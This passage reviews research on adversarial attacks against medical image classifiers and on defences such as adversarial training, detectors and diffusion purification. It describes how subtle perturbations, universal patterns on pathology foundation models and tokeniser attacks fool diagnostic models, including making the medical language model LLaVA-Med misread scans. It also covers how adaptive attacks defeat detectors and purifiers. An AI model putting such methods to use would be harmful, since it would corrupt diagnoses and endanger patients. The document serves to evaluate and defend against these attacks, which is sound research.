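Finlayson's team trained three classifiers on public data. One looked for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) in fundus photographs, one for pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) in the NIH chest X-rays, and one for melanoma in skin images. All three used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and started from parameters learned on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. For the transfer attacks, the team trained a second network of the same design and built the altered images on that. The accuracies were:

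| | Fundus | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Projected gradient descent, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Projected gradient descent, transfer | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, transfer | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from an ordinary image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The last row is a control, in which the patch was a piece of the image that the classifier had most confidently assigned to the target class. This ordinary patch did far less damage than a computed one, but accuracy understates its effect. On the chest X-rays, it lowered accuracy by less than three points, while the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.54, close to guessing. When most X-rays in a test set are healthy, a classifier can lose nearly all its ability to find disease and still be right most of the time.

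The white-box attacks brought the AUC to 0.000 on all three tasks, which is much worse than guessing. Every sick patient scored lower than every healthy one because the attack used each image's correct label and pushed the score away from it. A real attacker would probably want to push scores in only one direction. For example, a surgeon who wants more operations would alter only the images of benign moles.

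Ma and colleagues repeated the three tasks with very small budgets. At 1/255, projected gradient descent reduced accuracy to 0% on the fundus photographs and chest X-rays and to 0.4% on the skin images, while the single-step method reduced accuracy on the skin images to 30%. On chest X-rays, even a budget of 0.3/255 reduced accuracy to 0.6%. Attacks on everyday photographs often need more than 8/255, so Ma and colleagues concluded that medical classifiers are easier to attack.

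They offer two reasons. First, texture covers much of the picture in some medical images, and gradient maps showed large areas where a small change affects the output. Second, and more important in their view, networks designed to tell apart a thousand kinds of object are too complex for a medical question with two possible answers. When they changed images step by step in a harmful direction, the error rose much more steeply for medical images than for photographs.

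But the comparison with photographs has weaknesses. The 8/255 figure comes from targeted attacks, which have to produce one particular wrong answer out of many, whereas any wrong answer was enough for Ma's attacks. Ma's chest X-ray classifier was also poor. It had an accuracy of 94% but an AUC of 0.61, against 0.94 for Finlayson's classifier on the same task. And a change of 0.3 grey levels would disappear if software saved the image with the usual 256 levels, because each pixel would round back to its old value. An attacker would have to alter the image after the software had loaded it, or use a file format with finer steps, as many X-ray files have.

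### What the attacker's model shares with the target

Few attackers would have access to a hospital's model, so transfer attacks, which are developed on a substitute model, are a better guide to the risk. Their results depend on how closely the substitute resembles the target, and Finlayson's substitute had the same design, ImageNet starting point and training data as the target.

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021) varied these one at a time in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*. Their attacker can alter images only as they enter the finished system, must keep the changes subtle, doesn't have the target's parameters and can't send it test images. They tested two network designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, on fundus photographs, the NIH chest X-rays and small pathology images of lymph nodes. Their budget of 0.02 applies to brightness values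 from −1 to 1, so it is about 2.5/255 on the usual scale. The table gives the target's AUC, averaged over the two designs and over single-step and repeated attacks. "Random start" means that training began from random parameters instead of ImageNet ones.

| Target and substitute | Fundus | Chest X-ray | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, ImageNet start | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, random start | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
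| Same design and data, both ImageNet start | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same design and data, both random start | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, different patients, random start | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different design, different patients, random start | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

On fundus photographs, the target model had an AUC of 0.86 without an attack. The attack completely reversed the model's ranking when the attacker's model and the target shared everything, but lowered the AUC only to 0.66 when they shared nothing but the type of data. When the attacker's training set was also halved, the AUC was 0.80. Training the two models on different patients was enough by itself to clearly weaken the attack, even though both groups came from the same collection. An outsider's attack using images from another country would probably be even less effective.

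Pretraining on ImageNet raised the fundus classifier's AUC from 0.86 to 0.94 and made attacks transfer much better between models that shared it. In pathology, pretraining did not improve accuracy, and attacks transferred less well between pretrained models than between models trained without ImageNet. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that the more a network keeps of what it learned from ImageNet, the more it resembles other networks pretrained on it.

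When the pixels of the fundus perturbations were shuffled at random, the AUC stayed at 0.85, which indicates that the harm came from the pattern of the noise and not just its amount.

Their attacks hardly affected fundus classifiers trained from random initialization on a tenth of the data, whose AUC fell from 0.61 to 0.60. This is not very reassuring, because a classifier with an AUC of 0.61 has little accuracy to lose. The version pretrained on ImageNet had an AUC of 0.88, which fell to 0.13 when the substitute model had the same architecture.

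These experiments also weaken the claim that medical images are easy to attack, because under Bortsova's assumptions the perturbations became visible before the attacks reached their full effect.

### Network size and design

Smaller networks may be more robust to attack. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, compared a simple five-layer network with ResNets of 8 to 50 layers. All of them classified about 97% of unaltered chest X-rays correctly. Under projected gradient descent, accuracy was 88% for the five-layer network, 15% for the 8-layer ResNet and 1% for the 50-layer ResNet. On cross-sectional scans of the retina, accuracy under attack was 78% for the five-layer network and 36% for the 50-layer ResNet.

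Rodriguez and colleagues chose the budget for each dataset that gave the widest gap between the best and worst networks, so other budgets would show smaller differences. Size also doesn't fully explain the results. On skin images, ResNets with 20, 32 and 50 layers kept 38%, 42% and 44%, so the deeper ones did no worse, while the five-layer network kept 93%. Something about the five-layer network's design other than its size may have helped. Still, a hospital choosing between two equally accurate models has some reason to prefer the simpler one.

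Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, compared convolutional networks, such as ResNet, which build up a representation of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels, with vision transformers, which cut the image into squares and compare every square with every other. The team trained both to identify three types of kidney cancer on slides from 897 patients and tested them on 249 patients from a hospital in Aachen. Both had an AUC of 0.96 without an attack. Projected gradient descent at a budget of 0.0015 reduced the AUC to 0.43 for the ResNet and 0.83 for the transformer.

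The team also ran six kinds of attack on 450 tiles, including AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. Among the ordinary models, every attack succeeded less often against the transformer at small budgets. A larger convolutional network trained on more data did not match it, so neither size nor extra data seems to account for the difference. The team found that the transformer's gradients were consistently smaller, so a step of the same size changed its output less, which may explain the difference.

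This advantage disappears at larger budgets. The success rates for projected gradient descent were:

| Budget | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 14% | 2% |
| 0.00075 | 35% | 7% |
| 0.0015 | 50% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 61% |

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.0015 is less than half a grey level, so rounding would remove the attack when the image is saved as an ordinary file. The transformer did clearly better only against changes that an attacker would struggle to deliver. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues recommend transformers for pathology because of their "inherent protection", but they tested no budgets between 0.0015 and 0.1, where a practical attack would probably fall.

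### Attacks on shared components

Many pathology systems now use a foundation model, a large network trained on huge numbers of slides, usually without diagnostic labels. The model turns each tile, a small section of a slide image, into a list of numbers called features, and developers train a small classifier on those features. Several foundation models are public, so an attacker can study the main component of a product without access to the product.

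Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, computed one fixed pattern that disrupts the features a model extracts from an image tile. Their algorithm adjusts the pattern to maximize the angle between the features of the original and altered tiles, so the attacker needs no diagnoses. During the search, the software randomly hides parts of the image and skips parts of the network, which keeps the pattern from depending too much on one model. The search used 900 tiles and took about 13 minutes on one graphics card.

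A universal pattern, meaning the same one for every tile, was built on a model called UNI2-h and tested on 7,180 new tiles with nine types of tissue. It reduced accuracy with UNI2-h to 12%, about what guessing would give. It also reduced accuracy from 97% to 26% with Virchow2 and from 96% to 49% with Prov-GigaPath, although neither model was used to build it. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. A pattern made for one particular tile always fooled the classifier on that tile but left accuracy on other tiles at 95%.

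In the journal version, *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the unchanged pattern to several more datasets and to two convolutional networks. On a set of lung and colon tiles, accuracy fell from 93% to 47% with one network and from 83% to 20% with the other. The attack can therefore transfer between different types of network.

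The pattern could change pixel values by up to 20 grey levels, about eight times Bortsova's limit, which makes the good transfer less surprising. The tests also used pre-cut tiles. In a hospital, software divides a whole slide into thousands of tiles and combines the results, so the pattern would have to line up with those tiles or work when shifted. Wang and colleagues expect whole-slide diagnoses to suffer as well, but leave that to further work.

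Image tokenisers are another shared component. A tokeniser replaces an image with a sequence of codes from a fixed list. A later program may rebuild an image from the codes and classify that, classify the codes directly, or give them to a language model that answers questions about the scan. In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) attacked four tokenisers using 256 chest X-rays, 256 fundus photographs and 256 skin images. Their main attacks could change each pixel value by at most about one grey level.

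The damage depended on whether the later program classified the rebuilt images or worked directly from the codes, so a robustness test of one route gives little information about the other. An attack that used the correct diagnosis and the classifier's gradients lowered the AUC on rebuilt images to 0.013 or less for all four tokenisers, but classification from the codes kept an AUC of 0.74 to 0.78. Another attack used only the tokeniser's public parameters and pushed its internal values as far as possible from their usual codes. The AUC on rebuilt images was still 0.85 to 0.92 after this attack, but for MedITok, a tokeniser trained on medical images, the AUC of classification from the codes fell from 0.92 to 0.24.

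The number of changed codes was also a poor guide to how much an attack lowered the AUC. A control attack on MedITok changed 99% of the codes but stopped pushing each code once it had changed, and the AUC stayed at 0.87. UniTok has the same design as MedITok but learned from general images, and its AUC fell only to 0.72 under the full attack. Medical training gave the best accuracy on unaltered images but no protection against the attack. Only two tokenisers were compared, so it isn't clear that medical training caused the weakness.

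The attack on the tokeniser also affected LLaVA-Med, a medical language model that answers questions about images, which used MedITok in this experiment. At a budget of about four grey levels, the model described advanced retinopathy in a healthy eye and called a malignant lesion benign. Only 1% of its answers remained correct, compared with 98% under the control attack. Loughzali's team used only 20 images from each dataset for this test, but an effect of that size is unlikely to be chance.

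### What a success rate counts

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these comparisons in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*. They tested 3,500 configurations across four datasets, seven attacks, seven networks and five perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Attack success rate had almost no correlation with three measures of how much the image had changed (−0.11 to 0.03 overall). When the budget grew sixteenfold, the success rate of transfer attacks on convolutional networks stayed between 75.5% and 79%. Curl and colleagues conclude that attack success is largely independent of how much the attack damages the image.

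There is a simpler explanation. All seven networks had their ImageNet parameters and no training on medical images. ImageNet networks sort photographs into a thousand everyday categories, none of them a type of colon tissue or a stage of eye disease. Curl and colleagues define success as the share of images that the network gets wrong after the attack, and they report no accuracy for unaltered images. If a is the accuracy before the attack and f the share of correct calls that the attack turns into errors, their success rate is

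(1 − a) + a × f

assuming that images the network already got wrong stay wrong. For a good classifier with a = 0.9, an attack that flips half the correct calls has a rate of 55%. A network that guesses among nine kinds of tissue has a = 0.11, so the rate is 89% even if the attack does nothing. With seven classes it would be 86%, and with five 80%.

Most of the errors counted as attack successes may therefore have existed before the attack, which would also explain why larger budgets made so little difference. The budget matters a great deal in trained medical classifiers. When Bortsova and colleagues raised theirs sixfold, the fundus classifier's AUC under projected gradient descent fell from 0.72 to 0.34. The attacks in Curl's experiment did have some effect, since white-box attacks succeeded more often than transfer attacks. But the near-zero correlations do not show that image damage and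 attack success are unrelated in a classifier that works.

For the same reason, Curl's finding that attacks transfer especially well between vision transformers, with success rates above 91%, doesn't contradict Ghaffari Laleh's results. Curl also reports that combining the gradients of several networks almost closes the gap between white-box attacks (93.4% success) and transfer attacks (92.3%). But the combined attack used every network in the target's family, apparently including the target, so it was hardly a transfer attack.

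It is not always clear what counts as a successful attack, even when the classifier is properly trained. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of attacks on chest X-ray classifiers. Nine of the studies considered only two classes, such as healthy and diseased, although one X-ray can show several diseases at once. Each study used a single chest X-ray dataset, and only five tested an attacker without full access to the model.

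With 14 findings per image, an attack's success rate depends heavily on whether successes are counted per finding or per image. If an attack has a 10% chance of flipping each finding, independently of the others, it changes at least one finding in 77% of images, so a paper could report its success rate as either 10% or 77%. Neither figure shows whether the changed findings mattered. Ghamizi and colleagues point out that confusing two diseases with the same treatment does less harm than confusing two with different treatments, and that some diseases occur together so often that the presence of one suggests the other.

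One proposed measure counts how many of the true findings are still among the model's highest scores after an attack. For an X-ray with three findings, it compares these with the model's top three. It accounts for diseases that occur together but ignores the operating threshold. A collapsed lung could stay in the top three while its score fell too low for the classifier to report it.

Disagreement between doctors also makes an attack's success rate harder to interpret. Attacks are most likely to flip the classifier's call on borderline images, which are also the ones radiologists are most likely to disagree about. If one radiologist would call an X-ray positive and another negative, an attack that changes the classifier's call moves it from one defensible answer to another. This could affect many cases, since in CheXpert the label "uncertain" is almost twice as common as "positive" for consolidation.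 Success rates would be more informative if researchers also reported them for just the images on which several doctors agreed.

### Who could alter an image, and why

Between the scanner and the classifier, an image usually passes through a hospital archive and several computers. Finlayson and colleagues argue that the likeliest attackers are people who already handle the images and have money at stake. They describe these hypothetical cases:

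| Attacker | Image | Call the attacker wants | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist paid per procedure | Borderline moles | Melanoma | Payment for unneeded surgery |
| Company testing a cancer drug | Scans that measure tumours | Smaller tumours | A successful trial |
| Insurer | Fundus photographs with mild disease | No disease that requires treatment | Fewer operations to pay for |
| Ophthalmologist | Every photograph, through a patch on the camera lens | Disease | More positive cases |

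The cases assume that an insurer or regulator relies on a classifier to decide on payment or approval. If a doctor reads every image and makes the decision, an attacker gains much less by fooling the classifier. Finlayson's team pasted patches into digital images, but a real patch on a lens would have to fool the classifier under the camera's actual focus and lighting.

None of these attackers would normally have the classifier's parameters, so the white-box results describe a worst case. But Bortsova's attacker, who can't test images on the target classifier, may be weaker than a real one. A dermatologist who regularly submits images sees the classifier's outputs and can learn from them. One attack that needs only a model's scores, the Square attack, succeeded on 24% of tiles against Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' ResNet at a budget of 0.0015, compared with 50% for projected gradient descent.

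Someone who can change an image in the archive may also be able to commit fraud more easily by replacing it with another patient's or editing the report. Finlayson and colleagues reply that X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs are nearly as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could detect a swapped image, while a slightly altered one would still match the patient. This is a good argument against swapping images, but it doesn't apply to editing the report. An attacker could also add or remove a tumour in the image, which might deceive the doctor as well as the classifier. Bortsova and colleagues consider this less likely because it is hard to make such changes look real.

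An outsider would first have to break into the system that holds the images. Bortsova's team cites an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. Access to these images would help an attacker train a substitute model, but being able to read them doesn't mean being able to change them. An outsider who could change files might find it more profitable to lock them and demand a ransom.

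None of these studies documents an adversarial attack on an imaging system in clinical use. Finlayson and colleagues mention a Florida dermatologist who went to prison for performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures, but they do not suggest that the fraud involved altered images. Loughzali and colleagues call LLaVA-Med a "deployed" model, but they tested it in their own experiment, not in a hospital's system. Because these studies are laboratory experiments and did not search incident reports, they can't establish that no such attack has happened. A successful attack could also look like an ordinary classifier error, and a hospital that did not keep the original image would have nothing to compare the altered one with.

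## Experiments on defences against altered images

Researchers have tried three main ways to protect classifiers from these attacks. Adversarial training changes the classifier, detection is meant to identify and reject altered images, and purification cleans every image before the classifier processes it. The impressive figures reported for all three depend heavily on how hard the researchers tried to break their own defences.

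### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average error. Adversarial training looks for the parameters with the lowest error after the worst permitted alteration. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, write this as a min-max problem, in essentially this form:

min over θ of E [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ b of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

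Here f_θ is the classifier with parameters θ, δ is the alteration, b is the perturbation budget and y is the correct label. The inner maximum is the attacker's task and the outer minimum is the developer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the software approximates it by running a few rounds of projected gradient descent on the current images at each training step. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the error on the altered images. Each step needs new alterations because the classifier keeps changing. With ten rounds per step, training takes about ten times as long as ordinary training.

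Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, used a variant called TRADES, which minimises

error on the unaltered image + β × difference between the outputs for the unaltered and altered image

A larger β puts more weight on robustness. The researchers trained networks on five MedMNIST tasks with β at 5 and a budget of 4/255, using images of 32 by 32 pixels. They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack at the same budget. The table gives balanced accuracy, here the share of correct predictions in each class, averaged over the classes.

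| Task | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (colon tissue) | 76.1% | 57.5% |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | 83.7% | 73.9% |
| OctMNIST (cross-sections of the retina) | 72.6% | 59.0% |
| OrganSMNIST (organs on CT) | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| BreastMNIST (breast ultrasound) | 74.8% | 64.8% |

Under the same attack, ordinary networks misclassified every image except one from BreastMNIST. They did better than the adversarially trained networks on unaltered images, with accuracies of 88.6% on PathMNIST and 82.9% on OctMNIST. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by between 2 and 12 percentage points across the five tasks. If every error counts the same, the adversarially trained network gets more images right overall only if attackers alter more than about 18% of them for PathMNIST, or about 15% for OctMNIST.

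The remaining accuracy can also be too low to be useful. Dong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to give a yes-or-no answer on fundus photographs, a task where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Ordinary training gave 71.3% accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 gave 58.8%, which fell to 42.1% under AutoAttack at the same budget. Another form of adversarial training gave 55.0% on unaltered images and 49.2% under attack.

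### Non-robust features

The features that networks learn probably explain the loss of accuracy. A feature is a pattern in the image that correlates with a class. It is robust if the correlation remains under the worst alteration within the budget, and non-robust if a tiny alteration can make the pattern indicate another class. The shape of a kidney is a robust feature, while a faint texture that differs by a few grey levels may be non-robust. People usually can't see or interpret non-robust features.

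Mouton and colleagues tested whether non-robust features carry real information about medical images. They took the training images that an ordinary network classified correctly and picked a random class for each. They altered each image by up to 4/255 so that the network assigned it to that class, then labelled it with that class. To a doctor, the results would look like ordinary images with random labels. A second network trained only on these images still classified unaltered PathMNIST images with a balanced accuracy of 59.2%, compared with 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, the balanced accuracy was 81.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

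Only the alterations linked the images to their new labels, so the second network must have learned from patterns that people would not notice. Those patterns also helped it classify genuine images from the same source. Under AutoAttack, the networks trained this way scored 0% on all five tasks. Adversarial training discourages a network from using such patterns, so the network loses whatever diagnostic information they carry.

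Adversarial training does not always reduce performance on unaltered images. When Dong and colleagues trained classifiers on 8,000 NIH chest X-rays, adversarial training at 4/255 raised the AUC on unaltered images from 0.710 to 0.736. They suggest that the small alterations served as extra training data, which would help most when the training set is small.

### Detecting altered images

A detector is a second classifier that only decides whether someone has altered an image. Developers train it on both ordinary images and adversarial examples, and the system rejects any image the detector flags.

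Ma and colleagues found altered medical images surprisingly easy to detect. Two of their four detectors had an AUC above 0.98 against every attack they tried on fundus photographs, chest X-rays and skin images. The detectors used the classifier's internal features, which were very different for altered and ordinary images. On everyday photographs, detectors of this kind often have an AUC below 0.80 against some of the same attacks.

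Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, compared detection with adversarial training on three kinds of cancer image. Each pixel could change by at most 0.004, or about one grey level if brightness runs from 0 to 1. In the table, "mixed set" means equal numbers of ordinary and altered images.

| Accuracy | Lung CT | Mammography | Brain MRI |
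|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, unaltered images | 75.4% | 76.4% | 92.4% |
| Classifier, altered images | 25.6% | 23.9% | 7.7% |
| ResNet detector, telling altered from ordinary | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| Classifier, mixed set, no defence | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Classifier, mixed set, with detector | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Classifier, mixed set, adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |

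The accuracies on altered images are almost exactly 100% minus those on unaltered ones, so the attack seems to have reversed nearly every prediction, including the wrong ones, which became correct. An attack that pushed predictions away from the correct labels could have brought accuracy close to zero.

The last two rows are also not directly comparable, because the adversarially trained classifier had to give an answer for every image, while the detector could reject some. The accuracy calculation leaves out altered images that the detector correctly rejects. With a perfect detector, the result would therefore equal the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images, even though the patients whose images were rejected would still have no diagnosis.

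False alarms would be a bigger problem in a hospital than in a test set where half the images are altered. If one image in 10,000 is altered and the detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images, staff will investigate about 100 false alarms for every altered image.

Joel and colleagues found that alterations smaller than those in the table escaped detection more often but also did less damage. A more serious limitation is that their attacks were designed to fool only the classifier. In *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, Yao, He and colleagues (2023) showed that leading medical detectors fail when attacks are designed to evade them too.

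### Purifying images

Purification tries to remove the alteration and leave the diagnosis intact. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a version based on diffusion models, which are networks trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. The software first adds random noise:

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

where a is slightly below 1. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. The hope is that the added noise swamps the attacker's alteration and that the model removes both together.

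Ankile, Midgley and Weisshaar (2023), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, tried this on tiles from lymph node slides, some of which contain cancer. They tested 1,000 tiles at a budget of 2/255:

| Defence | Unaltered tiles | Altered tiles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 6% |
| Adding noise without removing it | 66% | 58% |
| Adversarial training | 70% | 57% |
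| Diffusion purification | Close to 87% | 75% |

Purification looks much better than adversarial training here, but the comparison is weak. Six of the seven network designs that Ankile and colleagues tried with adversarial training learned nothing useful, and the seventh was not the design used in the other rows. They suggest that the task itself caused these failures. A tile counts as positive if even one pixel in its central square shows cancer, so the classifier has to respond to very small details. Purification can destroy such details too, and one of their examples shows differences between the original tile and the purified one. Dong and colleagues give the same warning for medical images in general, because the part that matters for diagnosis often covers only a few pixels.

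It is also unclear whether the attack was strong enough to test the defence. Ankile and colleagues write that the attack took full account of the defence, but they describe it as maximising the classifier's error, without mentioning the purifier. They also chose the noise level by purifying images they had already altered. If the attack did not include the purifier, the 75% is probably too high.

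Other defences also act at the moment of use, including those that *Secure yet fragile* applies to models trained jointly by several hospitals.

### A diffusion model in the attacker's hands

Attackers can use diffusion models as well. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used an image generator, guided by a short text prompt, to rebuild each X-ray. They adjusted the internal representation of the prompt until the rebuilt X-ray fooled the classifier. The generator and a similarity measure keep the result close to the original, without a fixed limit on how much each pixel can change.

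They then tested defences on a classifier for 15 chest findings, which had an AUC of 0.799 on unaltered images.

| Defence | AUC, projected gradient descent | AUC, diffusion attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0.444 |
| Blurring | 0.512 | 0.458 |
| JPEG compression | 0.533 | 0.465 |
| Adversarial training, 50% altered images | 0.577 | 0.494 |
| Adversarial training, 75% altered images | 0.599 | 0.536 |

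Blurring and compression gave little protection. The stronger adversarial training recovered about a quarter of the AUC lost to the diffusion attack, which left the classifier only slightly better than guessing. It recovered about a third of the AUC lost to projected gradient descent.

This may understate what adversarial training can do, because Pal and colleagues describe adding ready-made adversarial images to the training set and retraining, whereas the min-max method generates new ones at every training step. Some of the classifier's apparent errors may also have been correct predictions. A clinician's interpretation changed for about a quarter of the altered images from the multi-disease test, so the generator may have added or removed visible signs of disease.

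### Why defences have looked better than they were

A defence can score well because the attack used to test it was weak. A common cause is gradient masking, in which the defence makes the gradient useless to the attack without removing the harmful alterations. Suppose a program rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attack which way to change the pixel. But 23 rounds to 16 and 25 rounds to 32, so an attacker can turn a change of two grey levels into a change of 16. The attacker can find such changes by calculating the gradient as if the rounding step were not there.

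*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) tests a two-part purifier. One part clips gradients, so the researchers calculated gradients only through the other, a diffusion model. Their result therefore does not show how well the complete defence would work against an attacker who found a way round the clipping.

Attacks may also stop too early. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 1/255, an attack that starts from the original image and takes five steps can't reach the edge of the permitted range. Strong attacks take far longer to run, which gives researchers a reason to avoid them. On Dong and colleagues' fundus photographs, the single-step method took 0.6 seconds, projected gradient descent 23 seconds and AutoAttack 739 seconds. At 8/255, one of their adversarially trained networks, which sorted the photographs into four grades, had an accuracy of 13.3% under the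 single-step method, 11.3% under projected gradient descent and 1.7% under AutoAttack.

Even a test with 100 steps of projected gradient descent may miss errors that more steps or a different kind of attack would find. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for robust classifiers of everyday photographs at 4/255. Eleven of them were 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points less accurate under AutoAttack than under the 100-step attack.

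A competent attack should never raise a network's accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, trained five networks on skin images at 2/255 and attacked them at 4/255. After adversarial training, their ResNet-50 classified 60.2% of unaltered images correctly, but 82.7% of those altered by the single-step method. The network may have learned to recognise the correct label from the pattern of the alteration. Its accuracy under a stronger attack was 27.9%. MobileNetV2's accuracy fell from 66.4% under the single-step method to 0.2% under the stronger attack.

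### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if the classifier labels it correctly under all of them. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size and use different measures of error. The third searches for the smallest alteration that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, the Square attack, tries random square-shaped changes. It doesn't use gradients, so it can succeed against defences that mask them. Researchers have no settings to choose, so they are less likely to run a weak test by accident. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust classifiers.

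*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) notes that a network trained on one type of attack can become robust to that type alone, which is another reason to use several attacks.

But AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks on a classifier, not designed for any particular detector or purifier. Testing those defences requires an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence. Against a detector, the altered image has to fool both the classifier and the detector. Against a purifier, the attacker has to calculate gradients through the whole cleaning process and average them over many draws of the random noise. Nie and colleagues calculated full gradients through their purifier and still reported better results than adversarial training, but they tested it on everyday photographs and faces rather than medical images.

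Medical researchers have been slow to adopt either remedy. Dong and colleagues list the attacks used in about 70 papers on medical defences, and only five of those papers used AutoAttack, which dates from 2020. Even among the listed papers from 2021 onwards, about one in nine used it.

The more detailed experiments also vary in which attacks they used. Of the nine that used medical images, three ran all of AutoAttack: those by Mouton and colleagues, Dong and colleagues, and *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training. Neethunath and colleagues ran two of AutoAttack's four attacks. Yao and colleagues used adaptive attacks, and Ankile and colleagues say they did too. Ma and colleagues, Joel and colleagues, and Pal and colleagues report neither AutoAttack nor adaptive attacks.

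### Other budgets and ordinary variation

A classifier that withstands every change of up to 4/255 also withstands every change of up to 2/255, because the larger set of changes includes the smaller one. Nothing follows for larger changes. Dong and colleagues measured how quickly the protection of their chest X-ray classifiers wore off under projected gradient descent:

| Largest change per pixel | AUC, ordinary training | AUC, trained at 4/255 | AUC, trained at 8/255 |
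|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.710 | 0.736 | 0.714 |
| 1/255 | 0.233 | 0.659 | 0.671 |
| 2/255 | 0.157 | 0.602 | 0.626 |
| 4/255 | 0.140 | 0.517 | 0.531 |
| 8/255 | 0.117 | 0.304 | 0.355 |

The classifier trained at 4/255 performed close to chance when attacked at that budget, and at 8/255 it ranked patients worse than chance. Training at 8/255 helped only a little. On PathMNIST, *SORA* reports an accuracy of 84.9% on unaltered images and 35.5% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The latter is well below the 57.5% that Mouton and colleagues found at 4/255, though the two studies used different networks and measures of accuracy.

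Robustness may also weaken on images from another hospital. Dong and colleagues adversarially trained a model that links images with text on MIMIC chest X-rays from Boston, then tested it on other collections. With the best of three training methods, the AUC under attack was 0.694 on CheXpert, 0.541 on the NIH X-rays and 0.505 on PadChest. They conclude that robustness carries over well to other datasets, although an AUC of 0.505 is about what guessing would give.

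A classifier that is robust to changes within a per-pixel budget may still fail on a rotated image or an X-ray rebuilt by a diffusion model. Many ordinary differences between scanners also exceed the budget. A 10% increase in contrast changes a pixel that is 100 grey levels from the midpoint by ten levels, while a budget of 4/255 allows only four. If scanner noise has a standard deviation of four grey levels, about a third of the pixels change by more than four. Such random noise usually does far less harm than an attack of the same size.

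Adversarial training can still help networks handle ordinary variation in images. Mouton and colleagues tested their networks on MedMNIST-C, a version of the test images with added noise, blur, contrast changes and compression. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training raised balanced accuracy from 24.9% to 45.8% on PathMNIST and from 27.7% to 60.9% on OctMNIST. It gave the best results on every task except PneumoniaMNIST.

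These gains are larger than the losses on clean images, so a hospital with varied equipment might find adversarial training worthwhile even if it does not expect an attack. But software produced all the distortions, and Mouton and colleagues did not test images from other scanners. They also did not try ordinary training on blurred and noisy images, which needs much less computation and might have produced some of the same gains.

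## Whether doctors notice altered images

Another defence is to have a doctor look at the image before anyone acts on the classifier's answer. Many papers suggest that this will fail because the alterations they describe are imperceptible. "Imperceptible" could mean that a doctor can't tell that someone has altered the image, or that the doctor would still make the same diagnosis from it. A doctor might think a grainy mammogram looks altered and still diagnose it correctly, but might make the wrong diagnosis after failing to notice that software has erased a tumour.

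### Noise and anatomical edits

Most laboratory attacks add noise to an image without changing the organs or lesions shown. Anatomical edits add or remove something a doctor would treat as a finding, such as a lung nodule (a small round growth). The edits in the studies below come from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

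Zhou, Zuley and colleagues argue in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021) that doctors can often catch a noise attack, because the classifier's answer won't match what the image shows. But an anatomical edit presents the same false evidence to both the doctor and the classifier. A classifier that reports a convincing inserted tumour is correct about what the image shows, and training it to ignore such tumours could make it miss real ones.

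### Diagnosis through noise

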